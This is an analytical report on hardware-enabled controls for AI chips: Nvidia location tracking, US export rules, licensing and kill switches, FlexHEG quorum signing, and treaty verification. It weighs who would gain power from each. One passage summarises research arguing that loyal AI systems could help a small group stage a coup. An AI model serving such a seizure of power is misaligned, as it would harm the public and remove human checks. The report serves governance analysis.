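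Wong had little reason to worry about part of the rule. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in figures from 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, because most were shipped straight to other countries. He was more concerned about the chips used by local companies. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, a phrase also used in the account of her talks with Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. She may need to persuade others more than Kessler, because BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

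Singapore also complains that it shares information with the US and gets little back. Its home affairs ministry says that US investigators did little to help Singapore's own inquiries despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If chips in Singapore reported their locations to Nvidia and BIS, Singapore's police might have to ask a foreign company or government to locate machines in their own city.

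European governments have mostly been arguing about other issues, such as Europe's freedom to sell to China. At the end of November the EU told Washington not to impose its chip restrictions on Europe's trade with China, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). ASML could also face new American pressure to sell less to China, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). Nvidia's tracking rule affects Europe's freedom to use the chips it buys, and would presumably cover European neoclouds such as Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) observed that Nvidia's control over its chips would no longer stop at the border.

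India is not among the five countries, so it mainly faces the worldwide part of the BIS rule. The rule restored older requirements under which the Gulf states already needed licences for advanced chips. Neither Indian nor Gulf officials appear to have objected publicly to Nvidia's tracking rule, and the large European neoclouds have been quiet too. The rule was only days old in early December, and a company waiting for chips has little reason to criticise its supplier. The clearest reaction from the trade still comes from Richard Rudometkin, the Nvidia reseller who was willing to use the tool. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" and that he couldn't yet tell whether they would slow his business.

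### Has verification won anyone more chips?

Supporters of location checks can reasonably reply that a country that can't buy chips has no practical control over them either. The Chip Security Act's sponsors hope that verification will let buyers get more chips with fewer conditions. Verification might also protect countries from unfair suspicion. Johari asked for evidence of who had re-exported chips, and reliable location records could either supply it or clear the tenants.

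The best evidence comes from the Gulf. Microsoft said it won US licences in September 2025 to send the United Arab Emirates the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, after agreeing to stricter safeguards. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, provided they met demanding security and reporting requirements. American officials had worried for years that chips in the Gulf might reach China, so the assurances seem to have helped.

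But those assurances were mainly promises about security, customers and reporting, and didn't depend on a new control built into the chips. The approvals also followed a wider deal in which the Emirates promised to invest heavily in the United States. They show that Washington will exchange chips for oversight and money, but not how much a location check alone would be worth.

Singapore's experience is less encouraging. In June 2025 it let BIS inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents on site, and its own police had been investigating since February. Seventeen months after the inspection, the United States still put Singapore on the list of five countries. American officials could answer that occasional visits are a weak check that location verification would replace. But the new rule's exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Singaporean company that could prove the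 location of every chip it owned would still not qualify.

No country yet appears to have received more chips or faster approval because its chips could report their location. Nvidia's requirement is too new to have had much effect, and the Chip Security Act would not require Commerce to reward anyone. Over the next year, BIS could fairly test whether location checks speed up approval by publishing how long it takes to decide on applications from buyers who use them and from those who don't.

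## Who would hold the controls, and would that concentrate power?

Usage licensing and remote disable would concentrate power, because whoever held a few signing keys could stop machines that other people had already bought. Location checks would mostly concentrate information, by showing Nvidia and the US government where chips were. That information would give them less leverage over a buyer than they already have from being able to deny it more chips.

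Nobody has settled who would hold the keys to a licensing scheme. Leaving them with the chipmaker would be simplest, since it already installs secret keys at the factory. But the chipmaker's government could then give it orders, so in practice the company and the government would share the power.

### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments gain power from networks that businesses built for their own convenience. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to join the ones that others already use. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The government may also be able to keep others from using the hub, which Farrell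 and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena, and the public found out only in 2006. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks.

Location records, metering and workload checks for AI chips would all produce the panopticon effect. Metering and workload checks are more valuable to a rival or a regulator than location records because they show who is training large models. Licences and disable commands would create a chokepoint.

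Farrell and Newman add that a government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States, for example, could collect huge amounts of data from American internet companies, but it had no institution that could make those companies cut other countries off.

AI chips are in much the same position today. Washington has authority over the companies that design nearly all the advanced chips sold outside China, but it has no system for shutting off a chip after the sale. The Chip Security Act would create an institution to monitor chips. The bill's sentence about kill switches is ambiguous, so it is unclear whether the act would also allow an institution to shut them off.

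### How few companies are involved

According to the best public estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any they rented abroad.

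The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership, because most of these companies rent chips out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half.

Even fewer companies make the chips. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading American designs, and only ASML sells the machines it uses to print the finest circuits. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

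The chip's designer matters most to who holds the keys, because it chooses which keys the chip accepts. TSMC could refuse to make new chips but couldn't license those already made. If Nvidia put licensing circuits in all its chips and held the signing key, within a few years one company could stop more than half of the world's AI computing.

If chipmakers held the licence keys, the keys would not restrain Google, because it would be licensing itself. Google's own chips made up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and it kept almost all of them.

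### A refused renewal, week by week

Suppose Congress has made usage licensing compulsory for exported chips, and a neocloud in Johor owns 100,000 chips as powerful as the H100, about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each chip has a 30-day licence, and the expiry dates are spread evenly, so Nvidia's licensing server normally renews about 3,333 licences a day. Then the Commerce Department orders Nvidia to stop renewing them.

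| Time since the order | Chips still running | What the neocloud faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 76,667 | Failed renewals that at first look like an ordinary outage |
| 2 weeks | 53,333 | A customer training a model on 60,000 chips has had to stop |
| 3 weeks | 30,000 | Most tenants have lost service or left |
| 4 weeks | 6,667 | Only the most important work continues |
| 30 days | 0 | Nothing runs |

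The neocloud can choose which work to keep running. If a hospital group needs 5,000 chips, the neocloud can move the group's work to the chips whose licences expire last and keep it going for 28 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the neocloud will lose about $72 million in the first month and $144 million in every month after that.

Small changes to the design would alter this considerably. If every licence expired on the same date, the company might have weeks to negotiate, but then all its chips would stop at once. If each licence allowed a fixed amount of computing, as in Petrie's circuit, the company could make it last longer by using its chips less. Under RAND's gentler scheme, the fleet would keep running at 1% of its speed, doing the work of 1,000 chips.

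Parties other than Commerce could also cause a refusal. Nvidia might stop renewing licences because of an unpaid bill, or because an American court ordered it to in a lawsuit. Licences could also lapse through neglect. The US government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025. If an official had needed to approve each renewal and had been sent home, every 30-day licence would have expired before the government reopened. A server that renewed licences automatically would avoid that problem, but somebody would still control the server.

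A refusal would be much harder to contest than to order. Existing export rules let companies appeal against many BIS decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, and the decision usually stays in force during the appeal. If Congress gave licensing the same legal protection that the June 2026 amendment gives to location checks, the company couldn't bring the ordinary kind of lawsuit against a federal agency. A foreign company operating abroad would also have few constitutional rights. Nvidia could go to court on its customer's behalf, but it would be suing the department that decides on its export licences.

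Congress could step in, but the checks it is now considering would not help a buyer whom officials had treated unfairly. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced-chip sales, so legislators could only stop approvals they thought too generous.

Only someone with the signing key, or with authority over its holder, could reverse the refusal. If Commerce relented on the tenth day, Nvidia could restart the 33,333 stopped chips within hours, but the tenants who had left might not come back. The company's lenders would also know that the chips could be stopped again. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage". By that definition, Commerce would have most of the benefit before any chips stopped, because Malaysia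 could calculate the table's figures for itself.

### How a key holder could abuse the power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) see many good uses for controls on computing, but their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also has a chapter on the risks. They observe that control over computing is still fairly widely distributed, even though the supply chain for AI chips isn't. Giving a central authority more say over large amounts of computing would concentrate that control. They worry that companies would try to use the state's new power for their own ends, and that governments would use it to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities.

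Their evidence for the political risks comes from the general history of centralised power, so it can't show how likely a chip-licensing authority is to go wrong. They also think carefully limiting the authority's scope would reduce the danger. In 2022, only about one in every 400,000 chips made was an AI chip for data centres, so an authority could control all of them without affecting ordinary computers. This is a good answer to fears about people's laptops but a weaker one to fears about concentrated power, because a small number of chips can do much of a country's important work.

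Location records are the easiest to use secretly, because a chip's owner can't tell who has looked at them. Nobody could secretly stop 100,000 chips, but refusing to renew a smaller number might look like a fault. Suppose a newspaper rents 500 of the Johor company's chips, and the key holder finds out which ones and refuses to renew them. The company would see 500 failed renewals in a fleet where some chips fail every week. Slowing the chips would be even harder to notice.

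Large companies might get better treatment. Nvidia's tracking rule and the new BIS rule both make exceptions for American companies. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's five biggest customers provide a little over half of its data-centre revenue, so a small neocloud competing with them could reasonably doubt that it would be treated as patiently in a licence dispute. Nvidia can also influence the rules. According to Faisal, it lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, another chip-export measure, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million opposing his bill. Holding licence keys would give a chipmaker more reason to lobby and let it offer more to a friendly administration.

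The most serious fear is that a government holding the controls might turn authoritarian. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power in an established democracy. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems doing their work might not, especially if they were built to be loyal to one leader. The group would also be much stronger if nobody else had equally capable AI.

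Domestic licensing could help the group that controls it keep everyone else away from capable AI. A president could let the licences of hostile AI companies lapse while a loyal company's chips kept running. The current bill covers only exports, so it wouldn't permit this. But a manufacturer might well put the same licensing circuits in every chip to avoid the cost of a second design. A later government could then restrict domestic chips just by passing a new law or ignoring the existing one.

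An authoritarian government could send police to data centres at home even without chip licences, but licences would make its job easier. Refusing a licence takes only the few people who run the licensing server, whereas a raid needs officers to carry it out and staff who don't resist. Licences would make a much larger difference abroad, because the United States can't send its own police to data centres in places such as Johor, Malaysia.

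In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They include "authoritarian power grabs" among the ways such a project could fail, and they rate its risk of "bad lock-in", meaning a lasting and harmful political order, as high. These are their own judgments. But they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and they want much stronger controls on AI chips, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain their concern.

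### Do limited powers grow?

Civil libertarians often warn that a government that begins by checking where chips are will eventually decide who may use them. The record so far is mixed. Export controls have expanded, contracted and expanded again. The Chip Security Act became narrower between May 2025 and June 2026, but Nvidia's monitoring software went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year.

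The bill narrowed in public, where chipmakers and other critics could argue over each draft. Nvidia and the executive branch were able to expand their requirements just by announcing the changes. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a power is more likely to grow if its holder can extend it without asking anyone.

According to Ball, export controls grew because each restriction gave people a reason to smuggle or find a legal way around it, and officials then needed a wider restriction to make the first one work. Controls on chips could easily grow in a similar way. If smugglers disconnected their chips to avoid the location checks, officials would want usage licensing, which also works on disconnected chips. Congressman Foster's planned 2027 bill would take this step.

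Controls have so far expanded to cover more people, but they haven't gained new powers over those people's chips. SWIFT is the more worrying precedent because governments first used it to watch payments and, about ten years later, to block them. SWIFT could always refuse to carry a bank's messages, so nobody had to build anything new to block payments. But a strong licensing scheme for chips would need new circuits, which would give opponents several years to notice and object.

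### The power that exists already

Supporters of built-in controls can fairly say that a few parties already have enormous power over AI computing without such controls. BIS decides which countries may buy advanced chips. Nvidia decides who gets them first when they are scarce. It said on 30 November that it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries.

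This existing power is greater than it looks because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If sales tripled every year, each year's shipments would be about twice as large as everything the company had sold before. A country cut off from new chips would keep its old ones, but after a year it would have only about a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

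A government can already use an export ban to hold another country back over several years. Licensing would let it act faster, since a ban takes a year or more to hurt and a refused licence takes days. That speed will matter more as growth slows, because installed chips will then make up a larger share of the total. The argument that governments already have this power is therefore strong for location checks, which add no such speed, but weak for licensing.

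Verification might make officials' existing power less arbitrary if they used location records to approve or refuse individual companies instead of restricting a whole country. A refused company would also have evidence it could dispute. But the November 2026 rule on remote access does not count such records in a buyer's favour.

### Could the controls expose a secret bid for power?

Some supporters even argue that built-in controls could protect people from concentrated power. A company or government might secretly build AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to dominate the rest. OpenAI's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equal to between 2 and 3 million H100s, so such a project would presumably need millions more. If other parties could check what large groups of chips were doing, they might find out about the project in time to object.

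Location checks would contribute little to this. Google could switch a million chips from running its search engine to training a secret model without physically moving them, so their location records would not change. Metering and workload checks could detect the switch, but Ansari finds that the controls most useful for verifying treaties are also the least mature. The Chip Security Act would not help either, because it covers exported chips, and the most likely places for such a project include data centres in the United States.

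It also matters who receives the reports. If they go only to the US government, they could expose a company's secret project but not the government's own. A government could use the reports to find the most advanced private project and take it over. The reports would protect people from a government only if they reached someone it doesn't control, such as a court, a legislature or another country.

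Barnett and Scher propose something similar on an international scale, in which countries would build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Although the switch would cover the whole world, they rate its risk of bad lock-in as medium, below that of the American project, because many countries would have to agree to use it. The same chip design could serve either plan, so the rating depends on who can give the orders and whether the keys can be divided so that nobody can act alone.

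### Would rival chips limit the power?

A buyer who dislikes Nvidia's terms can look for another supplier. AMD and Amazon design competing chips, and Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom planned in 2026 to start selling Google's design to outside customers such as Anthropic. This competition limits what Nvidia can demand, but it does little to limit the US government, because all four designers are American and would have to obey the same order.

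The only large alternative to AI chips under American control is Chinese. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by specified chip speeds. But in April 2026 Epoch AI had no evidence of significant Huawei sales abroad. A Malaysian company that gave up American chips would probably have struggled to buy 100,000 Chinese ones.

Congress may keep Chinese chips a weak alternative to American ones. The MATCH Act, which is headed for the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would restrict Chinese chipmakers' access to the Dutch and Japanese machines they need. The act is meant to slow China down, but it would also leave other countries with fewer alternative suppliers if they objected to American controls.

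Over time, controls give people a reason to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman describe how Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War led Germany to develop wireless, and how China reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Ball thinks that once China has a leading chip industry of its own, controls on computing will stop working as a tool of foreign policy. That is probably right about China, but a company in Brazil would stay exposed to such controls until China exported good chips in quantity.

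CNAS estimates that if chip firms started now, full on-chip controls would not be in wide enough use until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few hands, which makes such controls practical, may not last much longer than that. Anyone who wants to use licensing as leverage may therefore have little time to do so.

Switching to Chinese chips would not necessarily free buyers from foreign control. Beijing could demand licence keys from Huawei as easily as Washington could from Nvidia. Two governments might then hold keys, each with power over its own chipmakers' customers.

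Two sellers would still be better than one for a country that hasn't bought yet, because they could compete to offer safer terms. The country would have much less protection after buying. The Johor company has 30 days before its last chip stops, but replacing the fleet and rewriting its software for a different make of chip would take many months. A cautious government could buy half its chips from each seller so that neither could stop them all, but it would have to pay for two sets of software and engineers who understood both.

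The threat of losing customers should still restrain the United States somewhat. Farrell and Newman, drawing on earlier work by Drezner, think the United States is most likely to lose its power over networks if allies conclude that it is abusing that power and leave. European governments accepted much American pressure in finance because they shared its aims and gained more than they lost. If the United States refused even once to let a friendly country's hospitals use their chips, those governments could decide that accepting its control over chips is not worth it. But leaving would take years, and it would take longest for the countries that had trusted the United States enough to build everything on its chips.

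## Can the controls be designed so that no single party can abuse them?

Engineers could design a chip so that no single government or company could change its rules, and they could make a location check reveal very little. But buyers would still have to trust whoever made the hardware, and most of the better designs aren't working products yet. Legal limits would be quicker to adopt, though a later legislature could repeal them. Inspections and inventories don't require a control in the chip, but they let outsiders into the data centre.

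### A box with a second processor

FlexHEG is the most detailed attempt at a control that rival states could share. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a small computer called a guarantee processor. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. It can also combine signed readings from thousands of other enclosures into one statement, such as that training a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without giving the exact figure or describing the model.

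If someone tries to open the enclosure, a sensor wipes the private key so the box can no longer sign anything. The sensor may also blow the chip's fuses. It works separately from the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off by sending a message. Someone who stole every signing key might still stop a chip by changing its rules, but couldn't destroy it remotely.

In the mildest version, the owner chooses what to prove and can refuse a request, and the box enforces nothing. In a stronger version, the guarantee processor's firmware contains rules, and the chip stops working unless the owner installs an approved update about every three months.

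Whether one party can abuse the controls then depends on who can approve an update. Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree). If the owner sets the rules, nobody else gains any power, and the owner might use the rules to prove to a customer that a model can't be moved off the device. If one government sets them, FlexHEG is usage licensing that the owner can't remove, and the objections to licensing apply more strongly.

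The founding *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" without new hardware. That flexibility is useful if the dangers of AI change, but it should worry buyers, because a device bought to count operations could later require permission for them.

### Five signatures out of seven

Suppose the United States, China, India, Japan, France, Britain and Brazil each hold a signing key, and any five can change the rules. They are considering a limit on large training runs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for this kind of approval. It would work as follows:

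1. Engineers write firmware containing the limit, and each state's experts examine it.
2. Each state that approves computes the firmware's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with its own key.
3. The chip's owner loads the firmware and signatures into the box. The guarantee processor computes the fingerprint itself and checks each signature against the seven states' public keys.
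4. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each state once, so five American signatures count as one.
5. If it finds five valid signatures, it accepts the firmware. If it finds four, it keeps the old rules.

The American government can't change the rules alone, and neither can a hacker who steals its key. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of at least five being stolen that year would be about one in 500 million. In practice the risk would be higher, because several states might store their keys in equipment with the same flaw.

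If *k* of *n* states must approve a change, any *k* of them can impose it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it.

| Approvals needed | Smallest group that can impose a rule | Smallest group that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

### What a quorum can't prevent

Five states could use the system against the other two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. The five might also make their control permanent by deleting the other two states' keys, because Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change who approves later updates. To prevent this, the states could require all seven signatures for any change to the list of signers.

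Powerful states would probably demand a veto over every rule. But if seven states must all approve each update and the firmware expires every three months, any one of them can threaten to let everyone's chips lock by withholding approval. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips would gain most from making this threat.

The states could set a lower threshold for extending the current rules. If one signature were enough, no state could lock the others' chips by refusing to sign, but a state that disliked a new limit could secretly extend the old firmware in its own data centres. Requiring four signatures would make that harder, but any four states could then lock the chips by withholding theirs.

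Licences could favour the owner by letting a chip run with a licence from any one of the seven states, so that all seven would have to refuse before it stopped. That would protect a neocloud in Johor from being shut down over a dispute with the United States. But China could license smuggled chips, so the United States couldn't use the scheme to enforce its export controls.

A quorum of governments also gives little protection to people whom all those governments dislike. Malaysia might share a vote with other small states, but a dissident group would have no vote. *International Security Applications* therefore suggests building a permanent "bill of rights" into the hardware, under which a small enough group of chips could always run any computation. This would be very hard to build, and Petrie and Aarne add that engineers couldn't fix a security flaw in these rules without the users' cooperation.

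### Who checks the box?

Requiring signatures prevents abuse only if the processor enforces the requirement. A dishonest manufacturer could secretly add an eighth public key, or make a processor that accepts the manufacturer's firmware without any signatures.

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and having inspectors compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Random checks work best against widespread cheating. If a manufacturer altered 500 processors in a million and inspectors scanned 300, they would have only a 14% chance of finding an altered one. But if all 500 were going to the same defence ministry, the ministry could detect the tampering by scanning any one of them. Buyers should therefore choose some of the samples themselves, even though a thorough examination may destroy the processor.

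Another option is to put three guarantee processors from different makers in each box and follow the majority. One dishonest maker then couldn't approve a false update, though Petrie and Aarne warn that it might still sabotage the chip through its processor. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, cites a US military research project from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. That would help with accidental firmware bugs but not with a secret circuit.

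China summoned Nvidia over functions that the company denied existed, so it is unlikely to welcome an American-made enclosure whose declared purpose is to monitor a chip and perhaps stop it. The United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. Petrie and colleagues propose that rival states review the design together, take samples apart and monitor the factories. This might be acceptable under a treaty, when each side had something to gain from the other's restraint, but it is much harder to imagine as a condition of an ordinary sale.

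FlexHEG is also far from ready. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the full design still needed research and that nobody had worked out how much it would slow the chip. The developers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI work, counting from when the chipmaker began, which means between mid-2030 and late 2034 if it began now. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster, perhaps by replacing the card that connects a server to the network, but an owner could disconnect it more easily.

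### Proving less about location

A regulator that pings a chip to check its location can promise to keep only a yes-or-no answer, but it would be safer if the regulator never received anything more. A guarantee processor could do the calculation itself and sign a statement that the chip was outside China, though both sides would have to trust that hardware.

*Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic way to prove that a device is in a permitted region without revealing its exact position. One application it suggests is proving that a chip is in a US data centre. Trusted servers send timed challenges covering every place the chip might be. The chip answers those for its real position and sends dummy replies to the rest. It encrypts all the replies with a key it has committed to in advance, so the servers see the same pattern of messages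 wherever it is. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its position is in the permitted region without revealing anything else.

The chip could also make a sealed record of its location every day. An owner accused of smuggling could open the record for one date and keep the others sealed.

Several cheaters working together can defeat any such system that uses only ordinary signals and makes no further assumptions. Girish and colleagues therefore either use quantum signals, which no AI chip can handle, or assume there is only one cheater. That assumption might be reasonable if nobody can extract the chip's private key, so the method still depends on secure hardware. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the servers follow the rules, though they may try to learn what they can from the data they receive.

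The network address on a reply could still reveal the site's location. Sending the reply through a relay would hide the address but add delay, making the chip harder to locate. The method is still theoretical. It would matter most to military data centres, since commercial ones are usually publicly identified.

### Seeing without a veto

Designers of a licensing scheme could let one party see which chips are running and leave the power to refuse licences with another.

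Suppose Malaysia's government signs the licences for chips in Malaysia, and each chip keeps a signed record of the licences it has used. American inspectors can read the records but can't issue or refuse a licence. If 5,000 chips kept using licences after disappearing from their data centre, the inspectors would notice. The US government could respond by refusing further sales, as it can now, but the remaining chips would keep working.

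Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that can both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "controllable pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development on chips already in use. Someone who expects an emergency that requires such a halt will find a system that can't stop chips from running inadequate.

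The Malaysian design would protect the country from the US government, but the Malaysian government would still sign the licences, so the design would not protect a Malaysian newspaper from it. The United States would also need to trust records made under the Malaysian government's control. No such scheme is in use. It would need the same circuits as ordinary licensing, so whoever controls the firmware might later give a foreign government a veto.

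### Could the controls verify a treaty?

The case for checking without enforcing is stronger when rivals make a treaty. *International Security Applications* models two powers that have agreed to limit AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the side that cheats first wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

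*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, *q* has to stay below 74%. Fast detection lowers *q* because the other side can start racing before the cheater gets far ahead. But if *W*, the value of winning, is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win.

The model also gives a reason to avoid locks. If one side secretly learned to bypass the rules on its chips, the other might need a long time to unlock its own, and the cheater's lead would grow. With verification alone, both sides could respond immediately, but both would also have huge numbers of unrestricted chips that they could use in a dangerous race.

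Controls built into chips cannot find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest point of AI treaties. They cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites may miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Of the eight proposed agreements they reviewed, seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches.

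Some researchers want to verify what happens in a data centre from outside the chip:

- Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but would be inefficient at joining a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and wouldn't need to see any code.
- Network taps would copy or check the data moving between machines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that they must intercept nearly all communication to be effective.
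- Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record fingerprints of everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that its operator couldn't change the story later. This tries to avoid the problem of finding a processor that both sides trust. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), leaves undeclared data centres outside its scope.

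These are still research projects. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes tests on two servers with eight H100s each. The tests begin with three claims, including one about where computing takes place. An independent team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Those conditions are valuable because Lucid has an interest in the technology succeeding. But tests on two servers can't show whether a method would work across a country.

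A treaty could also concentrate power through its membership rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with auditors who could test whether random chips were busy without learning what they were computing. Only countries with approved regulation could import advanced chips. The audits would reveal little about users, but whoever decided which countries' regulation to approve could keep a country out of advanced AI.

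### What could a law forbid?

Congress could adopt legal limits much sooner than engineers could build FlexHEG. The most useful limit would be an outright ban on remote disabling of chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act has no such ban, although the Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A ban should cover private requests to chipmakers as well as formal rules and export licences.

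Several other limits would help:

- **A narrow purpose.** Officials could use location records to investigate illegal diversion, but not to gain an advantage in trade talks or to identify a cloud company's customers.
- **Court review.** If Congress ever allowed usage licensing, a judge should approve any refusal first, and licences should renew automatically during the case. Otherwise, a company with 30-day licences might win in court after its last chip had stopped. CSIS described the 2025 draft as barring features that disable chips without due process, which is more protection than the June 2026 text offers.
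- **An expiry date.** Congress could let the powers lapse after five years unless it voted to renew them. Owners can uninstall location software when that happens, but licensing circuits would remain, so the law should also require a final licence that never expires.
- **Published audits.** These could show how many chips officials checked, how many failed and how many of the failures were false alarms. Auditors should also have a deadline for disclosing security flaws.
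- **A ban on domestic use.** This would have to stop agencies from buying location data as well as from requiring it, since Nvidia already collects some.

Congress has so far adopted only parts of these safeguards, and all of them would depend on American institutions. Congress could give foreign owners a right to sue, or Nvidia could promise compensation in its contracts and let a neutral arbitrator decide disputes. Either measure would make abuse more expensive, but a future Congress could still override it in a crisis. A chip with no disabling circuit is safer than one with a circuit that is illegal to use, although the maker could still write new firmware for it.

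### Checks that need nothing in the chip

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings for several of these methods and adds who would gain power from each.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
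| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Inspectors, and the host government that admits them |
| Live video tour | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | The auditor who directs it |
| Recall of random chips | New | High | Relatively invasive | BIS, which would keep the register and briefly hold the chips |
| Tracing of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Whoever may inspect companies' records |
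| Audit of cloud customers' computing | New | Medium | Relatively invasive | Auditors who learn who uses how much |
| Timed location check, for comparison | New | High | Not invasive | Whoever runs the landmark servers |

"Invasive" here refers to access, so it doesn't measure everything a method reveals. An inspector may see a data centre's layout and equipment but learn nothing about its tenants' work, while an auditor who never visits could discover that one tenant had suddenly rented 20,000 chips.

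None of these methods lets a foreign government stop a chip remotely. The host country keeps control of the building and the electricity, and can shut everything down if it has to. That makes inspections easier to reconcile with sovereignty than usage licensing, as long as the host agrees to them.

Inspectors can still be fooled. In the $2.5 billion smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put copied serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose having inspectors check that the machines work. Video tours could also be faked with AI, so the auditor should ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack. A written inventory or an operator's signed statement is cheaper and less intrusive than an inspection or a video tour, but it is of little use unless someone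 checks it and can punish a lie.

The recall of random chips is the most unusual idea. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a company had diverted 5% of its chips, the chance of catching it with *m* requests would be about 1 − 0.95^*m*, so BIS would need 59 requests for a 95% chance. Avellar and Grunewald expect recalls to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace. They cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, which is 45 chips for an owner of 10,000. But 59 recalls would more than double the number of chips that owner had to remove that year.

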